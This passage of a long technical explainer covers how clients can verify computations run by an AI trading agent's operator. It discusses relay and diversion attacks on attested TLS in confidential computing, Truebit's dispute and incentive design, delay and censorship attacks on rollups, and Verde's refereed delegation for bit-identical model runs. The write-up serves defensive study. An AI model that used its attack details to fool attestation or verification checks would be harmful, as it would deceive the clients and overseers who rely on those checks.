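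Most of the fixes Shen and Qin propose are for future chips. They want AMD to write-protect the fuses and drop a feature that lets an owner substitute a different root key. AMD could also derive each signing key from the firmware's actual contents as well as its version number, so malicious firmware would get a useless key. But then a machine could no longer attest as an older version, and AMD couldn't release two different builds under one version number.

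One vulnerable machine can endanger clients who meant to use a secure one. In *Move fast, make shit*, deeglaze points out that a cloud provider decides where each job runs, so it can send a chosen target's job to the one machine whose secrets it has extracted. The trading operator can do much the same by deciding where the client's connection goes.

### What attested TLS is for

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. It opens each connection with an exchange of messages called the handshake:

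1. The client sends a random number and its half of a key exchange.
2. The server replies with its own half, and both sides compute a shared secret.
3. The server sends a certificate with its name on it and signs the conversation so far, which proves that it holds the matching private key.
4. Both sides derive the keys that will encrypt the actual data.

Before the trading client sends the password for its exchange account, it needs to check that the connection ends inside a TEE running the published program. An ordinary certificate shows only that the connection ends at the operator's website. Attested TLS combines the handshake with remote attestation to show that it ends inside that TEE. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) described an early version for Intel SGX, known as RA-TLS.

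In RA-TLS, the TEE produces its report before the handshake, so an attacker may be able to replay an old one. A later proposal to the IETF put a fresh report inside the handshake, and several companies built products with similar designs. Both RA-TLS and the IETF proposal sent the report in place of the usual certificate.

### The right software on the wrong machine

A measurement identifies software, and the same software can run on any number of machines. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) showed that neither design verifies the server's identity. An attacker who controls part of the network can redirect a client to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. At the FOSDEM conference in 2026, Sardar gave the example of a connection redirected to a different data centre, which the client can't notice because the measurement doesn't include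 the server's hostname.

This is called a diversion attack. It does little harm if the other server is uncompromised, since the client still reaches a genuine copy of the program. But an attacker who has compromised one TEE anywhere could redirect any of these connections to that machine. A Milan server with a known root secret would be enough, because its owner can claim any measurement.

In a relay attack, by contrast, the client receives evidence from the right machine while it is connected to the wrong one. A weak form of attested TLS puts only the client's nonce in the report. The trading operator could exploit this as follows:

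1. The client opens a connection and sends a nonce. The operator's ordinary server answers.
2. That server passes the nonce to a real TEE running the published program.
3. The TEE returns a fresh, genuine report, and the server forwards it to the client.
4. The client's software finds the right signature, measurement and nonce. It then sends the exchange password, encrypted with keys that it shares with the operator's server.

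Unlike a report forged with a stolen root secret, the report in this attack is entirely true, but it describes a machine at the other end of someone else's connection. The client has good evidence that the published program is running somewhere, but no evidence that this program will receive the password or write the list of trades.

### Seven ways to tie a report to a connection

A better design includes something specific to the connection in the signed report. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, modelled seven candidates for this in ProVerif, a program that searches a protocol's design for attacks, and found all seven insecure. A later IETF draft, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues' *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), lists where companies and standards authors have used them.

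| | What the TEE adds to the report | Known uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The random number from the client's TLS message | Meta's Private Processing, originally |
| 2 | A separate nonce for attestation | |
| 3 | A value computed from the client's opening message | |
| 4 | The server's public TLS key | |
| 5 | 2 and 3 together | |
| 6 | 2 and 4 together | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, an industry consortium's demonstration, Meta's updated design |
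| 7 | 2, 3 and 4 together | A version of the IETF proposal |

The researchers wrote their requirement as a formula:

Accepts(*e*, *x*) and Issues(*e*, *y*) imply *x* = *y*

Here *e* is a piece of attestation evidence, *x* is the key of the connection on which the client accepts *e*, and *y* is the key of the connection for which the TEE issues *e*. In a relay attack, the client shares *x* with the operator's server, the server shares *y* with the TEE, and *x* and *y* are different.

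TLS produces several keys, so the requirement has three levels. At level 1, *x* and *y* are the shared secret from the key exchange. At level 2, they are the key that encrypts the client's part of the handshake, and at level 3, the key that encrypts the client's data, such as the password. Level 3 implies the other two. A report signed in the middle of a handshake can't meet level 3, because the level 3 key depends on later messages and doesn't exist yet. According to the researchers, the core problem is that when the TEE signs, the client has agreed on a secret with someone but hasn't yet established who it is.

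ProVerif's results depend on the abilities the attacker is assumed to have. If the report contains only a nonce, the attacker only needs to pass that nonce along. The fourth and sixth methods include the server's public key, so the operator's server would also need the matching private key to complete the handshake. Sardar and colleagues assume that this key can leak. A bug in the program might reveal it, or somebody outside the TEE might have generated it and supplied it when the program started. The random numbers used to generate it might also be predictable. In AMD's Zen 5 processors, one instruction could return insufficiently random values while signalling success, although nobody has shown that this exposed any product's TLS key.

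The main disagreement is whether such leaks are likely enough to worry about. Sakurai, whose TEE Anchor issues custody endorsements, classes designs that put the server's certificate in the report as robust, and only those with a bare nonce as weak. An ordinary website has the same exposure, after all, since a thief with its private key can impersonate it. But clients use attestation because they don't trust the operator, who has far more opportunity than a distant thief to extract a key from the machine. TEE.fail extracted this kind of key from a confidential virtual machine.

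### CVE-2026-33697 and the products affected

The public vulnerability entry for the relay attack, CVE-2026-33697, was published on 26 March 2026 and covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in confidential virtual machines. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-28509* (2026) describes the weakness as architectural, affecting both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. It rates the severity 7.5 out of 10, a score that already accounts for the attack's complexity and need for local access. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, the attacker must first extract the TLS key, through physical access or an advanced attack on the processor.

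Sardar and colleagues compare this score with those of hardware attacks and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. TEE.fail and WireTap have no catalogue entry, and several other attacks score between 2.5 and 5.9. The comparison is not very informative. TEE.fail presumably has no entry because manufacturers consider physical attacks out of scope, so the missing entry doesn't show that it is harmless. An attacker might use TEE.fail to get the key needed to exploit CVE-2026-33697.

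In August 2026, Cocos AI published two further advisories, both rated 9.1. One describes a flaw in its checks on AMD machines, which could accept a report even if the field meant to tie it to the connection was empty. A relay attacker would then not need to extract a key. The flaw was a programming error, which is easy to fix once someone notices it.

The draft also records how the affected developers responded up to September 2026.

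| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Advisory on 23 March, two more on 16 August |
| Industry consortium's demonstration | Archived on 22 July |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Advisory on relay attacks on 29 July; still vulnerable, according to the draft |
| Privasys | Advisories on 3 September; moved attestation to after the handshake the next day |
| Meta's Private Processing | Changed from the first method to the sixth; still vulnerable, according to the draft |

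After hearing from the researchers, Cocos AI's developers, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, publicly discussed the limits of their design in *TLS and TEEs*. Meta's case shows that a serious review can leave such a problem in place. Trail of Bits had listed 28 findings, and one, rated high, was that the attestation was not tied to Meta's own machines, which is the condition for a diversion attack. Sardar notes that the audit did not use formal methods. On 20 October 2026, after the draft, Meta published a third version of its technical paper on the system, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), so the design may have changed again.

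In July, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported the attacks together with doubts from Germany's federal cybersecurity office about whether confidential computing can give Europe control over its own data. Van Lare (2026) objects in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the flaw lies in one way of binding a report to a connection, and that the hardware's root of trust is intact. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but is right about where the flaw lies. This matters because developers can replace a protocol with a software update, whereas AMD can't replace the start-up code in a Milan chip.

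### Attesting after the handshake

Sardar and colleagues recommend moving attestation to after the handshake. By then both sides have the keys that protect the data, and the TEE can include a value derived from them in its report. In a relay attack, the TEE would include a value for its connection with the operator's server. The client would compute a different value for its own connection and refuse to continue, even if the operator had stolen the TEE's private TLS key. The client must finish this check before sending anything secret.

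Sardar (2026) knew of no attacks on this approach as of April (*Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*). It requires no change to TLS, keeps the ordinary certificate, and lets the client request a new report while a connection is open. Sardar considers a report during the handshake unnecessary complexity, because a trading client that stays connected for days would want new reports anyway.

The IETF's Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group is addressing the problem. According to Sardar, it is the first IETF working group with formal analysis in its charter. The original proposal was withdrawn on 23 July 2026. A successor keeps the report during the handshake and allows a second one afterwards. Sardar and colleagues reply that the second report may prevent relay attacks, but that the first then serves no purpose. Until the group settles this, developers have no finished standard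 to follow.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes another design, TLSLatch, which leaves both the TLS messages and the server's software unchanged. A gate on the client's side lets the opening message through and holds everything else back while the TEE attests that the server's half of this connection's key exchange came from inside its protected area. If the check succeeds, the gate releases the client's data; otherwise it discards them. This ties the attestation report to a value made for one connection rather than to a longer-lived key. But the TEE still signs before the handshake has finished, so the design deserves the same formal scrutiny as the seven methods above.

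For the trading client, these repairs deal with relays but only partly prevent diversion. An ordinary certificate stops outsiders from redirecting the connection because they don't have the operator's private key. The operator has the key, so it can still redirect the connection to any machine, including a compromised one that doesn't actually run the published program.

Sakurai argues that a custody endorsement counters both attacks. In this view, diverting a connection is dangerous only if it leads to a machine that somebody can physically attack, and an attacker can't feasibly extract a TLS key for a relay if a trustworthy organisation guards the server. This is persuasive where an attack requires physical access. But remote administrators can extract the root secret on Milan processors, so the client should refuse that generation as well as require an endorsement.

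The client can also rely less on the connection. If the trading program puts a hash of its list of trades into each report, as Proof-of-Guardrail does with replies, a relay cannot change the list undetected. The operator's server would still have read the exchange password before passing anything on.

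## Truebit: settling disputes and paying people to check

Optimistic verification does not depend on a secret key inside a chip, so attackers cannot forge its evidence by probing memory or exploiting firmware flaws. But a referee without enough computing power to repeat the computation has to decide which side of a dispute is right, and somebody needs a reason to re-run it. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) addresses both problems with a system called Truebit.

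Truebit settles disputes on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs called smart contracts. Every computer that maintains Ethereum repeats each step of a smart contract, which makes the result trustworthy but limits contracts to tiny computations. With Truebit, an operator runs a large computation on its own machine and posts only the answer, backed by a deposit.

### Finding one wrong step

Suppose a program takes 1,048,576 steps to turn the day's prices into a list of trades. The operator posts a list, but a challenger re-runs the program and gets a different one. The referee can run only one step of the program.

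The program's state after each step is the full contents of its memory and its position in the code. Both sides record all their states, but a state is far too large to post on a blockchain, so they summarise each one with a Merkle tree. To build the tree, a computer cuts the data into small pieces and hashes each piece. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash is left. This last hash, called the root, changes if any piece of the data changes.

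The tree also lets someone prove what one piece contains without showing the rest. They supply the piece and the neighbouring hash at each level, and anyone can recompute the root from these. For a memory of 1,048,576 pieces, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes.

The two sides agree on the state before step 1 and disagree on the state after the last step. The operator posts the root of its state halfway through, and the challenger compares it with its own. If the roots match, the sides part ways somewhere in the second half. If they differ, the trouble started in the first half. The same comparison then halves what remains. If the operator's error is in step 700,000, the search goes like this:

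| Halving | State compared | Same root? | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | Yes | 524,289 to 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 786,432 | No | 524,289 to 786,432 |
| 3 | 655,360 | Yes | 655,361 to 786,432 |
| 4 | 720,896 | No | 655,361 to 720,896 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 699,999 | Yes | 700,000 |

Twenty halvings are enough because 1,048,576 is 2 multiplied by itself 20 times. A computation a thousand times longer would need only ten more.

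The operator then reveals the few pieces of memory that step 700,000 reads or changes, with Merkle proofs that they belong to the states before and after the step. The referee runs the step and checks whether the result matches. Either side also loses if it misses a deadline, so a liar can't avoid losing by not responding. To save time, Truebit has the operator post several roots per round. With 16 at a time, the search takes 5 rounds instead of 20.

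Teutsch and Reitwießner credit the essential idea to Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, who designed it for a user who sends the same work to several cloud companies, at least one of which is honest.

The procedure works only if a step gives the same result on every machine. Truebit therefore specifies one simple virtual computer for disputes, at first a Google design called Lanai and later one based on WebAssembly, a standard format for running code in web browsers. Language models running on graphics processors don't give identical results across machines by default. Challengers also need the whole program, the weights and the inputs to start a dispute, even though the dispute makes only a small part of the computation public. Outsiders therefore can't challenge a trading operator that keeps its strategy secret.

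### How often somebody has to check

Suppose an operator gains G by cheating undetected and loses its stake S if a challenger catches it. If the chance of a successful check is p, cheating brings in on average

(1 − p) × G − p × S

This is negative, so that cheating fails to pay, when

p > G / (G + S)

Suppose the trading operator swaps in a model that buys $10,000 of worthless shares from the operator itself, just within the cap. With a stake of $100,000, p has to exceed 10,000 / 110,000, or 9.1%, so checking one result in ten would be enough.

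If the operator has twenty clients and cheats all of them at once, it stands to gain $200,000 but can lose the $100,000 stake only once, so p has to exceed 66.7% instead of 9.1%. This assumes that a check exposes all twenty frauds or none. If challengers check each fraud separately and the operator keeps the proceeds of those they miss, the threshold is about 50%. An operator's stake therefore gives a client little assurance unless the client knows how many other results it backs. The operator would have to deposit $2 million to bring the threshold for all twenty back to 9.1%.

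### If nobody cheats, checking earns nothing

The formula treats p as fixed, but p depends on whether people find checking worthwhile. If challengers earn money only by catching fraud, and the threat of being caught deters all fraud, challengers earn nothing and stop checking, which makes fraud profitable again. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) called this the verifier's dilemma, writing about the miners who then maintained blockchains such as Ethereum. Nobody paid miners to check other people's blocks, and those who checked carefully fell behind in the race to add the next one.

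The forum post *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard* summarizes the dilemma as "If cops are paid per crime solved, there will be no police." Teutsch and Reitwießner blame the dilemma for an incident in July 2015 that temporarily derailed the Bitcoin network.

Game theory gives a more exact answer. Neither "always check" nor "never check" is stable, so the only equilibrium is one in which both sides act at random, each just often enough to leave the other indifferent. Suppose a check costs c and a successful challenger receives a share a of the stake. If the operator cheats with probability q, a check earns q × a × S on average. The checker is indifferent when this equals the cost:

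q = c / (a × S)

With c = $1, a = 0.5 and S = $100,000, the operator cheats on one result in 50,000. By the earlier formula, the checker must check 9.1% of results to keep the operator indifferent between cheating and honesty. The checker therefore misses 90.9% of frauds, so about one result in 55,000 is an undetected fraud. If each one costs clients $10,000, they lose an average of 18 cents per result.

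Many clients could accept that. A larger stake also helps. With $1 million at stake, the operator cheats only once in 500,000 results, but the checker examines only about 1% of the results because there is so little cheating to find.

In *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, Mamageishvili and Felten (2023) analyzed a fuller version in which checkers also post deposits and lose them if a fraud goes undetected. In their example, a check costs $1, the operator's deposit is $1 million, each checker's is $100,000, and a successful fraud steals $1 billion. A single checker checks 99.9% of the time, and the operator cheats about once in 1.1 million results. With twelve checkers, the chance that at least one checks is still 99.9%, but each checks only 44% of the time and the operator cheats nearly six times as often. Each checks less because it relies on the others and has to share any reward,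 so extra checkers are useful mainly as cover for those that go offline.

People don't randomise as precisely as the model assumes, so these figures are best read as showing the direction of each quantity's effect. Mamageishvili and Felten expect real systems to do better than the model, since some checkers are altruistic or care about their reputation. Even without a reward, it can make sense for the trading client to spend $1 on checking to avoid a possible $10,000 loss. But a client able to re-run the agent on every decision could probably have run it without the operator.

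### Planting errors

Teutsch and Reitwießner considered paying people to check, but a lazy checker could take the money and report that all was well. A reward for finding errors avoids this, but attracts nobody if there are no errors to find. Truebit therefore requires the operator to submit a wrong answer in about one task in a thousand, and whoever challenges it wins a jackpot.

Nobody must be able to tell in advance which tasks have planted errors. The operator first posts the hashes of two answers, one right and one wrong. A random number determines which one it has to present. That number comes partly from the next block on Ethereum, which the operator can't predict, and partly from a secret that only the operator knows. After the deadline for challenges, the operator reveals the secret. If the error was planted, the challengers share the jackpot and the client gets the right answer.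 If the error was the operator's own, the halving procedure begins and the operator could lose its deposit.

Someone who spends $1 on each check finds one planted error per thousand tasks on average, so the jackpot has to be worth at least $1,000 to them. Clients fund the jackpot through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 500% to 5,000% of the task's cost, or an extra $5 to $50 for a $1 computation. That may be acceptable for an occasional task that controls a lot of money, but hardly for an agent that calls a language model hundreds of times a day.

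The jackpot also creates an incentive to cheat. If challengers split it, one of them could collect several shares under different names. Truebit therefore halves the total payout with each additional challenger, but this lets an attacker enter a hundred challenges against one planted error and reduce everyone's winnings to almost nothing. If this happens a few times, honest checkers might leave, and the attacker could then post a false answer that nobody checks.

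As a defence, Truebit has checkers pick tasks at random and join or leave according to how many the tax can support. If each task has five honest checkers on average, the chance that they all miss a particular false answer is below e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. This is much stronger protection than the 9.1% checking rate needed earlier, but paying for so many checks makes the tax high.

In the months after the Truebit paper was first released, other people pointed out five further attacks. In one, the operator publishes its secret early. Checkers can then see that there is no jackpot to win, so they stop checking and a false answer gets through. The proposed fix is to destroy half of the operator's deposit and give the other half to whoever reports the leak. The other four attacks also have proposed fixes, but a mechanism that needs this many patches is hard to trust before it has run for a long time with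 real money.

The contracts that hold the money can also fail. In January 2026, Truebit lost 8,535 ETH (Ethereum's currency), worth about $26.6 million, according to The Block's *Truebit's native token TRU plunges 99.9% after $26 million exploit* (2026). CertiK's *Truebit Incident Analysis* traces the loss to an arithmetic bug that let an attacker create Truebit's tokens for nothing and exchange them for ETH. The bug was unrelated to the dispute procedure, but a stake held in a faulty contract would be just as exposed.

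### Random checks and proof of checking

A cheaper approach is to check a random sample of results, chosen only after the operator has committed to its answers. Checking 10% of results at $1 each adds 10 cents per result and would deter the single $10,000 fraud. Deterring twenty simultaneous frauds would require checking about two thirds of results in the worst case, which would still cost far less than Truebit's tax. But someone has to pay for the checks, even though most find nothing, and make sure the checkers do them.

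Several designs therefore ask checkers for evidence of their work. *Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) proposes a test for checkers of optimistic rollups, which are blockchains that do their computing off Ethereum and post the results to it. A rollup's operator regularly posts the Merkle root of its latest state. Occasionally, the contract picks a random checker, who must supply the two hashes directly below the root within a time limit. A checker who has followed the computation already knows these hashes, and one who fails to answer pays a penalty.

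Staying attentive is worthwhile if

cost of checking ≤ chance of a test × penalty / number of checkers

Lee assumes that a checker's computer costs $600 a month, or about 14 cents for each ten-minute period. With ten checkers and a penalty of $498, a test in 0.28% of periods is enough to keep them working, and each checker would face one about every 75 days. The threat of a small fine can therefore work even if no fraud ever occurs, although somebody still has to pay the checkers enough to take part.

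The test shows only that a checker has the right hashes, so one diligent checker could compute them and pass them to the other nine. In Mamageishvili and Felten's version, each checker has to combine the result with a private key to find out whether it must respond. This stops checkers from copying one another's responses, but they could still share the result. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) comes closer to requiring independent work. It replaces the planted errors with several operators per task, each of whom mixes their own secret into a record of every step. Each operator then has to reveal one randomly chosen entry from that record, which an operator who had only somebody else's final answer would not have.

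### Operators who challenge themselves

A dishonest operator can also pose as a challenger under a second name. If a successful challenger received the whole stake, the operator could wait until somebody seemed about to expose it, challenge itself first, and get all its money back, so cheating would cost it nothing.

For this reason, designers usually withhold part of the stake from the winner. Truebit pays challengers at most half of the deposit. An operator that successfully challenges itself then loses $50,000 of its $100,000, and the checking rate needed to deter a $10,000 fraud rises from 9.1% to 16.7%. A smaller reward would make self-challenge more expensive but give honest checkers less reason to check. By the equilibrium formula, the operator cheats once in 1,000 results when the reward is 1% of the stake, compared with once in 50,000 when it is half. *Hollow Victory* (2025) examines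 how dishonest operators exploit challengers' incentives on optimistic rollups.

Arbitrum, a large rollup, has chosen a reward of 1%. According to its documentation, a bigger reward would lead honest parties to waste resources racing to make each move first. Arbitrum relies mainly on people who have their own money on the rollup and would lose it in a fraud. The documentation says that this doesn't fully solve the verifier's dilemma and that later versions could add tests of attention.

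### Delaying the verdict

An attacker may also profit just by prolonging a dispute. In a case that Teutsch and Reitwießner describe, a party will lose 1,000 ETH once a result becomes final. If the deposit is only 10 ETH, that party can pose as the operator, post a false answer and forfeit the deposit to gain time. *Solutions to Delay Attacks on Rollups* distinguishes such attacks, which aim to prevent any result from being accepted, from attempts to get a wrong result accepted.

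*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate version of this attack that worked against Arbitrum's original dispute system. The system settled disputes as a series of duels, and each party could fight only one at a time. An attacker could post one false claim and have many accomplices support the correct one. The accomplices would then challenge the false claim one after another, each playing as slowly as possible and losing on purpose. With ten identities, the attacker could hold up the system for about twenty weeks at a cost of ten stakes. To prevent this, Arbitrum let only a fixed group of well-known parties take part.

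An accomplice could support the right answer and still lose, because it had committed only to the final state and could lie about the states in between. In BoLD, which replaced the old system in February 2025, every party commits at the start to its entire history, using a Merkle tree of all its intermediate states. Only one midpoint fits a given history, so a party that starts with the correct history can't make a false move later. Because the dispute is between histories rather than people, if one honest party drops out, any other can continue from the same point without knowing or trusting the first. However many false claims the attacker makes, the dispute ends within two challenge periods, which on Arbitrum means seven days to object and up to seven more to settle.

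An attacker might instead try to exhaust the defenders' funds. Arbitrum recommends a deposit of 3,600 ETH for anyone who posts a result, with further deposits of 555 and 79 ETH as a dispute narrows. With these deposits, attackers must spend $6.46 for every $1 defenders need. But *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* points out that attackers have more to win, since a successful attacker could take everything on the rollup, while defenders gain none of it by winning.

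### Blocking the challenge

Truebit's design assumes that the challenger's messages reach the referee, although Teutsch and Reitwießner admit that blocked challenges could let false answers through with catastrophic results. An attacker could try to bribe whoever assembles the next Ethereum block to leave the challenger's message out.

A long challenge window makes censorship expensive. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that BoLD's one-week window contains about 50,000 blocks, and that an honest party needs to get at most 60 messages into them. The attacker has to keep bribing block producers for block after block, while the defender has to outbid it at most 60 times. The paper calculates that an attacker willing to spend $10 billion, roughly what it could steal from Arbitrum, would fail against defenders with $12 million. The defenders would need less than half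 of that if about 2% of block producers ignored the bribes.

The ratio of the two budgets equals the ratio of blocks to messages, about 833 to 1. If the ratio shrinks in proportion to the window, the defender's advantage would be 120 to 1 with a one-day window and only 5 to 1 with a one-hour window. A trading client would like results to be final within the hour, but a window that short makes blocking a challenge much cheaper.

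Sending fewer messages would also help. Teixeira's *Best of Both Worlds?* describes how some newer projects replace the halving procedure with a single zero-knowledge proof, a short cryptographic proof that one answer is correct. The challenger then has to deliver only one proof, but somebody still has to notice the fraud and produce that proof.

### When the agent has already paid

Arbitrum's challenge window protects users by delaying withdrawals to Ethereum. Users receive their funds only after the window closes without a successful dispute. If a challenger proves the result false, the withdrawal never happens.

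An agent's actions usually take effect at once. If the trading agent buys $10,000 of worthless shares on Monday and a challenger proves on Thursday that the operator swapped the model, the seller has already had the money for three days. The referee can take the operator's stake but can't reverse the trade. It also can't recall a confidential file that an agent has sent to the wrong person, and in that case the stake couldn't make up for the damage even in principle.

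Confiscating the deposit doesn't necessarily compensate the victim either. The client gets back the fee and tax for the computation, and the rest of the deposit goes to the challengers and the jackpot fund. The trading client might therefore recover $20 after losing $10,000. Teutsch and Reitwießner acknowledge that Truebit cannot estimate the economic damage from a false result.

Lengthening the window makes blocked challenges less likely, but it also lets more frauds build up against one stake. If the operator cheats each of its twenty clients out of $10,000 a day, after a week it can have 140 frauds, worth $1.4 million, still open to challenge. With a stake of $100,000, the chance of being caught would have to exceed 93% to deter it.

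One fix is to hold each payment until the challenge window closes. This could work for an agent that pays monthly invoices, but not for one that trades shares, because the price will have moved long before the order goes out. The operator could instead pledge its stake to the clients and keep the total value of open orders below it, so that the stake works like insurance. For a single large order, the client could have somebody re-run the decision before the agent sends it. The order would then wait only for the second run instead of a week, but the client would have to pay for that run every time.

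## Verde: disputes over bit-identical model runs

Re-running an agent's decisions exposes fraud only if honest runs produce the same results, but a language model's results on GPUs often vary between runs because computers round numbers.

### Why honest machines disagree

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The computer rounds each sum to fit, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, −1,000 and 0.4.

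- If it starts with the first two numbers, it gets 1,000 − 1,000 = 0, and then 0 + 0.4 = 0.4.
- If it starts with the last two, it gets −1,000 + 0.4 = −999.6, which it rounds to −1,000. Then 1,000 − 1,000 = 0.

If this total is a model's score for "buy" and the score for "hold" is 0.2, a machine that adds in the first order buys the share and one that adds in the second does nothing, even though no one has cheated.

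Real formats keep more digits, about seven in the 32-bit format, so the differences are much smaller. But a large model does billions of additions for every token, and sometimes two tokens score so closely that a small difference can change which one is chosen. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one different token can change the rest of the answer.

GPUs make this worse because they split each calculation among thousands of parallel threads. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains that different types of GPU divide the work differently, and that memory delays can also change the order of operations. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial APIs give varying answers even when users set the model to always choose the most probable token. Standard software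 settings can make one type of GPU reproduce its outputs exactly. But according to Gensyn, a company that builds tools for running models on other people's computers, an A100 and an H100 will still produce different outputs.

Under Truebit's rules, an honest operator and an honest challenger with different GPUs would get different hashes because of rounding errors. The search would find the first step where their results differ, and one of them would lose its deposit.

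In Srivastava and colleagues' method for training, the trainer and the auditor both calculate in 64-bit numbers and round each intermediate result to 32 bits. This usually removes the differences between their results. When a result lies almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers, however, one machine may round up and the other down, so the trainer logs its choice in such cases and the auditor copies it. The method produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU, for an image model with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2 with 117 million. Its drawbacks are the slower 64-bit arithmetic and the size of the log, which a later paper put at 18 MB for each training step of GPT-2.

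### One honest provider is enough

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), whose authors are mostly at Gensyn, presents a procedure for settling disputes about neural networks, also called Verde, and a library called RepOps that makes honest runs bit-identical. RepOps makes every machine add numbers in the same order, so there are no rounding differences to log.

Verde uses refereed delegation, an idea from Canetti, Riva and Rothblum that Truebit also builds on. The client gives the same job to two or more providers. If they all return the same result, the client accepts it. If the results differ, a referee, which can be the client and needs little computing power, queries the providers until it finds a specific error.

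If at least one provider is honest, the referee always accepts that provider's result and proves the others wrong. This is a much better guarantee than a majority vote gives, since nine colluding providers would outvote a single honest one.

The guarantee does not hold if every provider is dishonest. If they all return the same false result, there is no dispute. If they return different false results, the referee eliminates all but one and accepts the last, having no proof against the provider that sent it. Arun and colleagues therefore say the method needs enough providers who are unlikely to collude or to fail together, as they might if they all used the same data centre.

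Unlike Truebit, refereed delegation doesn't need jackpots to attract challengers, because the client pays for every run in advance. Paying for multiple runs at least doubles the cost. A provider could also save money by copying another's answer, so each one should commit to its answer before seeing the others', although two providers can still share an answer privately.

### Phase one: the first training step that differs

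Arun and colleagues explain the dispute procedure using training, where the amounts of data are largest. Training changes a model's weights slightly at each of thousands of steps. The weights after a given step form a checkpoint, together with the optimizer state (running averages that the training method needs). If two providers start from the same checkpoint and finish with different ones, they must have diverged at some step.

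The referee finds that step by comparing hashes of the providers' checkpoints. Verde has providers save only a few checkpoints during the run and produce the ones in between if there is a dispute, because hashing a checkpoint after every step would take too long. Hashing one checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took about 15 seconds on the researchers' computer.

Suppose the job takes 8,000 steps, each provider saves 20 checkpoints, and one of them cheats in step 5,217.

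| Round | Checkpoint every | Last match | First difference | Steps to re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 steps | 5,200 | 5,600 | 400 |
| 2 | 20 steps | 5,200 | 5,220 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 step | 5,216 | 5,217 | |

After the first round, both providers go back to step 5,200, repeat the next 400 steps and save checkpoints more often. After the second round, they repeat 20 steps. Truebit's method of halving the disputed range would also work, but sending 20 short hashes at once is quicker than exchanging messages one at a time.

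The two providers each re-run 420 of the 8,000 steps, or 5.25%. For a very long job with *N* checkpoints at each level, the share approaches

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

This is 5.3% for 20 checkpoints and 1% for 100. But more checkpoints take more storage. The weights of the 8-billion-parameter model fill 32 GB in the 32-bit format, so 20 copies need 640 GB and 100 need 3.2 TB. The optimizer state is twice as large as the weights, so a provider that stores both needs three times as much. The provider has to store the checkpoints every time, even though the re-running happens only if there is a dispute.

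### Phase two: the first operation that differs

Phase two narrows the dispute to one operation within step 5,217, such as a matrix multiplication. Without this phase, the referee would have to repeat the whole step, which would require downloading a full checkpoint and having enough memory to train the model.

A neural network is a graph of operations, each of which takes in arrays of numbers and passes on new ones. Verde puts the operations, including those that update the weights, in a fixed order. For each one, a provider records what the operation does, which other operations it connects to, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The provider then hashes each record and sends the list of hashes to the referee.

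The referee first checks that this list is consistent with phase one. A checkpoint's hash is the root of a Merkle tree built from these same records, so a provider can't describe the step differently in the two phases. The referee then finds the first record that differs and asks both providers to reveal it. How the referee proceeds depends on which part of the record they disagree about.

| Disagreement | Possible cause | How the referee decides |
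|---|---|---|
| The operation or its connections | One provider left out a layer | Compares both with the client's description of the model |
| An input that comes from the starting checkpoint | One provider used different weights | Asks for a Merkle proof that the input belongs to the agreed checkpoint |
| An input that comes from an earlier operation | One provider altered a result after calculating it | Looks up that operation's output, on which both agreed |
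| An output | One provider calculated it wrongly or made it up | Runs this one operation |

Only the last case requires the referee to calculate anything, and the calculation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the whole model. The largest operation in most language models compares every token of the text with every other token. The referee can split this operation into smaller multiplications that each need a few dozen megabytes of memory, so an ordinary laptop would be enough.

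### From training to an agent's answers

An agent performs inference, meaning that it uses a trained model without changing the model's weights. Arun and colleagues say that their procedure extends directly to inference. Generating one token takes the place of one training step, and copies of the weights don't need to be stored because the weights stay the same.

Suppose two providers run the trading agent's model on the same prompt, and one answers "buy 200 shares" while the other answers "hold". Phase one finds the first token where their records differ, and phase two finds the first differing operation within that token. If the first provider secretly used a smaller model, either its operations won't match the client's description or its weights won't match the published ones. Both providers also need the same random seed, the number that determines how the model chooses among likely tokens.

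A fixed seed also prevents an operator from getting different answers by rerunning the agent on the same prompt and picking the one it likes best. The operator could still try slightly different prompts, unless the client knows exactly what the prompt should be.

An agent calls its model repeatedly, so a dispute about an evening's trading would need one more level of search to find the first call where the two runs differ. If the prompts for that call differ, the cause is in the agent's code or in what its tools returned. A referee could determine which only with a record of every tool output. Even then, the referee would not detect a forged price in the record, because a re-run from recorded inputs does not check whether those inputs are genuine.

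As with Truebit, the method doesn't suit secret strategies or closed models such as GPT-5.1, because the second provider needs the prompts and the weights.

### What RepOps fixes, and what it costs

Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication. Each number in the result is a sum of products:

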